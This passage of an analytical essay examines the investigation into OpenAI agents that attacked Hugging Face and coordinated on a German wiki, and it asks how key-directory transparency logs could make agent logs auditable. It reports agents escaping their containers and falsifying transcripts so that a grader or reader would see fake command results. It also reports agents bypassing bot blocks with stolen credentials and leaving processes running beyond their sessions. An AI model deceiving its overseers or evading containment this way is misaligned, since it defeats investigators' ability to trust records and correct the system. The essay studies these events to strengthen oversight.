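The fuller set also allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. They had thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of some shared project, but it belonged to an agent, one of the main organisers. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were all small and obvious.

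### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators could test for missing transcripts because every message an agent posted to the board should have a matching action in that agent's transcript. They took 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI system search all the transcripts for the action that posted each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
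| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(The investigators' more detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its smaller figures must be wrong.)

In most of the six cases, either the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased part of it. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

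A sample of 100 supports these figures only roughly. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, the chance of finding at most one such message in the sample would be about 4% (0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99). The first figure is therefore fairly safe, though "well over" is a best guess. The second is less certain, because 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that 3–4% of activity was lost to resets is consistent with the second figure.

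The test starts from the message board, so it can't reveal an agent that joined the attack without ever writing there. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through its internal server. The investigators thought this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully.

A more basic limit is that both records came from OpenAI. If it had withheld one agent's transcript and deleted that agent's messages from the board, checking the sampled messages would not have revealed the gap. But other agents' transcripts would still show them reading and answering some of the deleted messages, so OpenAI would have had to edit those transcripts too. Nothing suggests that it tried, and doing so convincingly in the few weeks available would have been hard.

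### What rested on OpenAI's word

OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to compare them with.

They also saw very little from the start of the agreed period. Only one of their transcripts dated from before 6 July, when a wipe removed the earlier messages, and they saw no message board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from that time. OpenAI also reports that it preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July, so some record of those days may survive.

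There is a similar doubt about the copy of the message board. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages before it was copied. The investigators think this unlikely because they found no successful deletion in the transcripts and saw little reason for the agents to attempt one. However, they had no transcripts from those last days.

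The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, which even a basic log should record. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to restore this information. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a further check.

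Three people couldn't have read even complete records in six days, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and checked samples of its work. They sometimes took a while to notice its errors, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't have time to read some of its analysis.

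The investigators were doing a content audit, so more data gave them more to interpret. A log audit like Cloudflare's doesn't have this problem.

### The log at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had its own record of the attack and didn't need OpenAI's permission to use it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used an AI model running on its own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, it had worked out the order of events and which credentials the attackers had touched. It published these findings on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

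On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another service. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that the name of OpenAI's internal server had come up in its own investigation. This match is stronger evidence than either company's log alone, because each had recorded its part before knowing about the other's.

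Hugging Face's log has different gaps from OpenAI's. It covers what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems, whether or not OpenAI would have disclosed it, but it can't show why they did it or what they did elsewhere.

Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details. The main analyses they describe don't include matching Hugging Face's events to the transcripts one by one. Such matching would have been a valuable test, because OpenAI had no control over which events Hugging Face recorded.

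### A public wiki

A third record revealed agent activity on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, that the investigation hadn't covered. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to a timeline by Willison, a software developer, agents began posting there on 24 May 2026 and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

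Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter made it public on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Unnamed sources told them that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks and kept it quiet.

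The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* stressed that the researchers had only circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The researchers also traced repeated site visits to OpenAI employees, which is better evidence, though the employees might have visited for other reasons, such as curiosity.

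*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story and described it as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. The European Commission also confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. The episode as a whole can therefore be firmly attributed to OpenAI's agents, though that doesn't prove that they made every edit.

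OpenAI hasn't said when it found out. According to Nolan, the researchers noticed that the agents stopped soon after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had shut them down. If so, somebody at the company probably knew in June or early July.

OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI was right that the wiki activity fell outside the report's agreed scope. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations ask whether the behaviour is part of a wider pattern, but the agreement with OpenAI left that question out.

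Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers told them the models involved had tended to improvise unauthorised message boards since at least May. They don't name any public website in the footnote.

Later reports of other sites rest on weaker evidence. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) found that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and that nobody had traced most of the sites discovered later to any company. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't contacted him.

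Outsiders could examine DseWiki without asking OpenAI for data or accepting its choice of dates, but only because the agents had chosen a public site that records its edits. If agents misuse a company's private system, that company may have the only record besides the AI developer's, and it has to notice something wrong before it knows to check.

### How much access is enough

Wijk and colleagues believe that the investigation "sets a strong precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a report like theirs might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stand by their conclusions.

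The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which somebody has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get only days to read thousands of pages of logs. He is right about the time, but the comparison with destroyed wreckage is less fair, because OpenAI encrypted the main model instead of deleting it, and the final transcripts were nearly complete for the week of the attack. The comparison fits the days before 6 July better, since the investigators saw almost nothing from those days.

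David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because its access is entirely at the company's discretion. He wants dozens of people with no such relationship to OpenAI to have as much time and access as they need.

The course of the investigation supports Krueger's argument. The original plan was a single two-day visit. If the investigators had stopped there, their report would have been based on about 30% of the attack activity, and nobody would have measured how much was missing. They got the rest because they kept asking and OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it could have refused, and so could another company after a more embarrassing incident.

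### Inquiries that OpenAI can't decline

Governments have since begun to demand records. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the breach, including notes that its agent had left itself. California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The investigation extends beyond the Hugging Face attack to the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

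Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had served a subpoena too. The department had approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure a year earlier. Duball also mentions a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers.

Congress has had less success getting answers from OpenAI. Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan wrote to the company after the Hugging Face incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. Casar also told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the METR and Redwood investigation.

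According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, within 15 days in most cases and two days in the most severe. The European Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI's report on the wiki arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it met a deadline.

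A subpoena can cover events that OpenAI excluded from the METR and Redwood investigation, such as those in May and after 13 July. It also exposes the company to legal penalties if it withholds or destroys evidence. But it can't recover anything that OpenAI's systems never recorded or have already lost, and the state investigators will also face transcripts that are each millions of words long. As of early December 2026, none of these authorities is known to have published findings.

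## Which guarantees carry over from key directories to agent logs

A key directory works because the people listed in it have a reason to check their entries and something to check them against. The roles in an agent log are only partly similar.

| Key directory | Agent log | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, which lists the keys | Developer, which records the actions | The entries describe the developer's own agents |
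| Key owner (Alice) | User the agent acts for | She knows what she asked for, but not everything the agent did |
| Contact (Bob), who looks up a key | Counterparty | The action affects it whether or not it reads the log |
| Auditor | Auditor | Checking the log's growth is the same job, but checking the entries means reading them |

The biggest gap is in the second row. Alice's phone made her key, so it can detect a false entry. Suppose she gives an agent her passport number and asks it to book a hotel room for under $200. She knows what she asked for, the hotel knows what booking it received, and her bank knows what it paid. Together they can check most of the entry about the booking, but none of them knows what else the agent did with her passport number.

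When a developer's agents work inside its own systems, no outside user or counterparty sees even part of what they do. OpenAI was the developer, the user and the counterparty for everything that happened on its servers in July 2026. Hugging Face could check only the activity that reached its own systems.

A developer could bring counterparties closer to Alice's position by borrowing the prefix tree. McMillion counts people as owners of an entry if the operator must tell them about every change to it. A developer could therefore file each action under the name of the organisation it affects, and number the entries. The hotel would look up its own name, get proof that entries 1 to 7 exist and number 8 doesn't, and compare the entries with its own records. If it had received eight requests from the developer's agents, one would be missing from the log. The hotel would first need a reliable way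 to recognise those agents. None of the four log designs from 2026 organises its entries this way.

### An unaltered history

In a key directory, anyone who kept yesterday's tree head can detect a later change to yesterday's entries. This guarantee carries over almost completely to agent logs, because a Merkle tree works the same way for payments as for keys. But some practices that are harmless in a key directory would cause problems in an agent log.

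The option to delete old data doesn't carry over to agent logs. McMillion's design lets an operator discard old versions of an entry after a set time, because people mostly need the current key. An agent's latest action doesn't replace its earlier ones, so the log has to keep them all for as long as anyone might need to investigate.

Erasure on request is even riskier to carry over. A key directory can make an entry permanently unreadable and keep only its hash. If a developer could do this to its agent logs without outside approval, it could erase the most damaging entry and cite privacy law as the reason. An outside copy of the data would prevent this, as would a rule that suspends deletion during an investigation.

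Directory operators may also add dummy entries to hide how many users they have. AI developers have similar secrets. OpenAI, for example, removed some figures about the size of its experiments from the investigators' report. But dummy entries would make the total count useless to an auditor who couldn't open the entries. An agent log's auditor therefore needs the right to open any entry.

### A single view needs several readers

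Millions of phones read a popular messaging service's directory, so any of them might detect a second version. A developer's agent log may have only one reader, such as an investigator who arrives after an incident. The developer could then prepare a version for that investigator, and nobody else would have another version to compare it with.

The least demanding remedy is to publish the tree heads and keep the entries private. McMillion's anonymous check works this way, since only the tree head has to be available without a login. If a developer published a tree head every hour, and each was the same size as those in CONIKS, an outsider would need to store about 2.5 kB a day.

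It matters who stores the tree heads. A customer that depends on the developer may not want to look for discrepancies, whereas an insurer disputing a claim has a good reason to look for a second version of the log. One independent reader who keeps every tree head can expose a log that the developer later rewrote. Exposing a split view takes at least two readers who compare the tree heads they received.

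### Who can confirm that an entry is true

Hashes can't show whether an entry was true when the developer wrote it. If the log lists the price of Alice's room as $180, but the hotel and the bank both recorded $280, the log is probably wrong. For a step inside the developer's own systems, there may be no outside record to check the log against.

Even the developer may not know whether its logs are accurate. Some of OpenAI's agents believed that a grading program would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues describe how an agent broke out of its container, the closed-off environment in which it ran commands. It then started a background process that added false text to the result of any command containing a chosen word.

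On 11 July, agents found a way to replace a command's real result completely. One tested this with a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. Its transcript shows the result "SPOOFTEST" and no pause, because the command never ran. Within hours, other agents could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another.

A log built from these transcripts would pass every log audit. OpenAI wouldn't have lied, since each entry would be an accurate copy of a false report. Wijk and colleagues know that their search for falsified results missed several cases. The agents' preparations did appear in the transcripts, so a careful reader could find them. A better defence would be to place the recorder outside any machine the agent might take over and compare the recorder's entries with a separate record of network traffic.

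An agent's written reasoning calls for similar caution. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. It treats written reasoning as valuable evidence, but also cites research in which models learned to hide their reasoning about cheating after researchers penalised them for it. A log can establish what a model wrote, but not whether that reasoning led to its actions.

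The developer may not know the cause either. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, the company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause it. Ezell and colleagues use this case to show why investigators need to know how a developer trained a model as well as what the model did.

### Missing actions

Completeness is the weakest of the four guarantees for agent logs, because an agent's payment goes through whether or not anyone logs it. With a key directory, by contrast, an attacker can't use a false key that isn't in the directory if the app requires an inclusion proof.

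Omissions can also be accidental. Of the 100 messages that Wijk and colleagues traced, two came from an agent that had lost part of its transcript when its container was reset. In its later reasoning, the agent mentions messages it didn't remember sending.

Whether an agent's log is complete depends on what counts as an action. In one case, an agent started a background program that posted a message whenever a file-archiving tool ran. One of those messages appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ends. The transcript contains the command that started the program, but not what the program did later. Key directories avoid this problem because a key change is a single, well-defined event.

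### Making omissions harder

Counterparties could refuse any action that arrives without proof that the developer has logged it. Before an agent paid a supplier, the developer would log the payment and give the agent an inclusion proof. The agent would send this proof with the payment order, and the bank would check it before paying. McMillion describes a similar arrangement for keys, in which Alice sends the proof of her key in her message so Bob doesn't have to contact the log. The agent's proof would have to state the amount and payee, and the bank would have to accept it only once. Otherwise, the agent could use one proof for two payments.

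Waiting for receipts could be slow. If the log published a new version every five minutes, as WhatsApp's directory was designed to do, an agent making 40 payments one after another would need more than three hours. The protocol that McMillion describes avoids most of this delay by adding new entries immediately.

Refusing connections that lack receipts suits banks and business software providers, which already know who their customers are. It wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the agents were using stolen credentials. When Hugging Face rejected some of their connections as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, the agents looked for a way around the block. A website can't require receipts only from agents unless it can tell which visitors are agents, and requiring receipts from everyone would shut out its human visitors.

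A less disruptive remedy is for both sides to keep signed receipts. The developer signs a description of each action, and the counterparty signs an acknowledgement. If the developer later leaves a payment out of its log, the bank has the developer's signature as evidence, which is much stronger than an entry in the bank's own records. At about 100 bytes each, receipts for 17,600 actions would take less than 2 MB. Getting many organisations to agree on a format and protect their signing keys is harder. Receipts fail if both sides want to hide the action, or if the developer is its own counterparty.

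An outside log operator can stop the developer from withdrawing an entry, but it sees only the actions that the developer sends it. It would also become an attractive target for attackers. OpenAI's agents shared working credentials and attack methods on their message board, and an outside operator holding such records would have to protect them at least as well as OpenAI did.

Attested recording software can keep actions from being left out of the log, but only if agents can't bypass it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and each other, through a server meant for installing software packages. A chip's attestation that the recorder was running could be accurate even while agents acted unrecorded through a route like this. Attestation is still probably the most useful of these remedies for actions inside a developer's own systems, where no independent party can refuse an action or keep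 a receipt.

### The three modes on an agent platform

Under McMillion's contact monitoring mode, users and counterparties would have to check the entries that concern them. This could work for payments, which both sides already reconcile with their accounts. It would fail for internal actions and for people who don't know that an agent has affected them.

A third-party auditor would catch a developer that rewrote its log's history, without reading any customer's data. Someone with more access would still have to examine the entries' content.

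Third-party management, in which an outside company runs the log and the developer signs each new entry, would be weaker for agent logs than for key directories. The developer could refuse to sign an entry for an embarrassing action, and the manager would have nothing to publish.

Allowing counterparties to submit entries too would partly fix this. A website could file its own account of an attack, and the manager would store it alongside the developer's account, or alone if the developer had not filed the account it should have. People would also submit mistaken and malicious complaints, so someone would have to investigate them. The manager would also see nearly everything, possibly including customers' documents. This mode seems best suited to a limited set of serious actions, such as payments and changes to other organisations' systems.

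### What a sample can show

An investigator with an independent record, such as Hugging Face's, can test a developer's log for omissions by picking events at random from that record and looking for each one in the log. Picking entries from the log instead would test whether they were true, but it could not reveal missing ones.

Suppose the investigator checks 100 outside events and finds them all. If 3% of the outside events were missing from the log, the chance of this result would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The missing share is therefore probably under about 3%. (A handy approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of events checked.)

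That result is only limited reassurance, because a sample can easily miss a small omission. Kuan, who wrote *halo-record*, puts the Hugging Face attack at roughly 17,600 actions. Suppose the developer left out 17 of them, or about 0.1%, which might be the actions that copied private code. The chance that a sample of 100 contains none of the 17 is about (1 − 17/17,600)^100, or 91%.

| Outside events checked, all found in the log | Likely upper limit on the missing share | Chance that 17 omissions out of 17,600 escape |
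|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,850 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 17,600 | 0% | 0% |

If both records include accurate times and a shared identifier for each one, a computer can compare all 17,600 events. Sampling is mainly useful when each match takes judgement, as it did when the investigators traced messages to transcripts. An investigator can also check every event of a dangerous kind, such as each use of an administrator's password, and sample the rest.

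None of this covers actions that the outside party didn't record. A developer that wanted to hide something would have reason to leave those actions out of its log, and even a full comparison wouldn't reveal them.

### Who appoints, pays and limits the auditor

The auditor's independence matters for both kinds of audit, but in different ways. A log audit follows fixed rules, so the operator has little to negotiate, and the main danger is that the auditor will sign two versions of the log. In a content audit, someone has to decide which period to examine, which records to request and what to publish. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had the final say on all three.

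One commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations. The commenter suggested that if companies won't agree to this voluntarily, the law should require it for incidents above a set severity. That would address the problem of scope more directly than changing who pays, since OpenAI chose the dates even though Wijk and colleagues took no fee.

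Log auditing also depends on very few companies. The Next Web considers Trail of Bits a good safeguard against a dishonest Cloudflare, but this safeguard covers only Signal. WhatsApp and Messenger, which Cloudflare also audits, have no other known auditor.

Cloudflare's auditor for Signal uses a verification method from Meta's open-source directory software, so a fault in that method could affect Cloudflare's audits of all three services. Signal has Trail of Bits' separate program as a safeguard, and outsiders can recheck WhatsApp's published proofs with other software.

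Outsiders can't repeat a content audit in this way because they don't have the records. They have to rely on an auditor, and there are few of them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a shortage, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. There are also few large AI developers, so an auditor that offended one could lose much of its business.

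### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires developers of the most heavily trained models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Similar laws in California and New York don't require an audit.

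The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's own premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The state also receives a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and $3 million for later ones.

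The law doesn't require developers to log their agents' actions. The audit covers a developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, along with related duties such as reports on new models. The plan must deal with risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If a developer promised in its plan to log its own agents, an auditor could reasonably ask to see the log. But the developer writes the plan, so it could leave that promise out.

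The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full title, as cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins, if a federal law with equivalent standards passed, Illinois could let developers comply with that law instead of the state's own.

### What auditors say they would need

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding system with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers. They say that the top two are not yet feasible, so by their account no audit available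 today could rule out such deception.

They would also go further than Illinois on auditor independence. They propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one does for American accounting firms. Some contributors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows, though the rules would bind those organisations too.

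Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days as a company changes its systems, so they want automated monitoring between deeper examinations. A continuously audited log would suit this well, because an auditor who returned a year later could confirm that the developer hadn't rewritten the records in the meantime.

### Fixing the account early

The best argument for a developer-run log is that a developer that publishes a tree head every hour commits itself to its records before anyone knows which of them will matter. To hide an action safely, it would have to recognise the danger and leave the action out of the log within the hour. OpenAI did not connect its agents with an attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

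This argument has limits. Staff sometimes do know early, as when OpenAI looked into an alert on 27 June. A developer could also exclude a whole category in advance, such as all activity during training. But an outsider can ask about such a broad exclusion before any incident, and might learn something from the answer.

Suppose OpenAI had logged every agent run in this way from 26 June, and an outside witness had stored the hourly tree heads. By 20 July the witness would have had about 576 of them, or roughly 60 kB. The investigators could then have checked each transcript against these tree heads, instead of relying on OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts since the agents produced them.

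The log would also have helped the investigators date events, because each entry would fall between two dated tree heads. Those bounds would have caught the largest errors in their estimates. The investigators saw only one transcript from the days before 6 July, and with the log they would have known how many entries existed for those days.

The greatest benefit would probably have been to give investigators a fair sample on the first day. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose the log listed 30,000 runs, of which 700 had joined the attack. If the investigators had picked 300 entry numbers at random and OpenAI had opened those entries, they would have expected to find about seven attackers, and could have estimated from those seven that between 300 and 1,400 agents had taken part. Instead, they began with about 80 transcripts selected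 by OpenAI's staff and couldn't tell how much was missing.

The log might not have changed the investigators' main findings, because nothing suggests that OpenAI altered the transcripts. It wouldn't have exposed the agents' false command results or restored what the resets erased. OpenAI would still have decided which weeks the investigators could examine and which questions they could ask.
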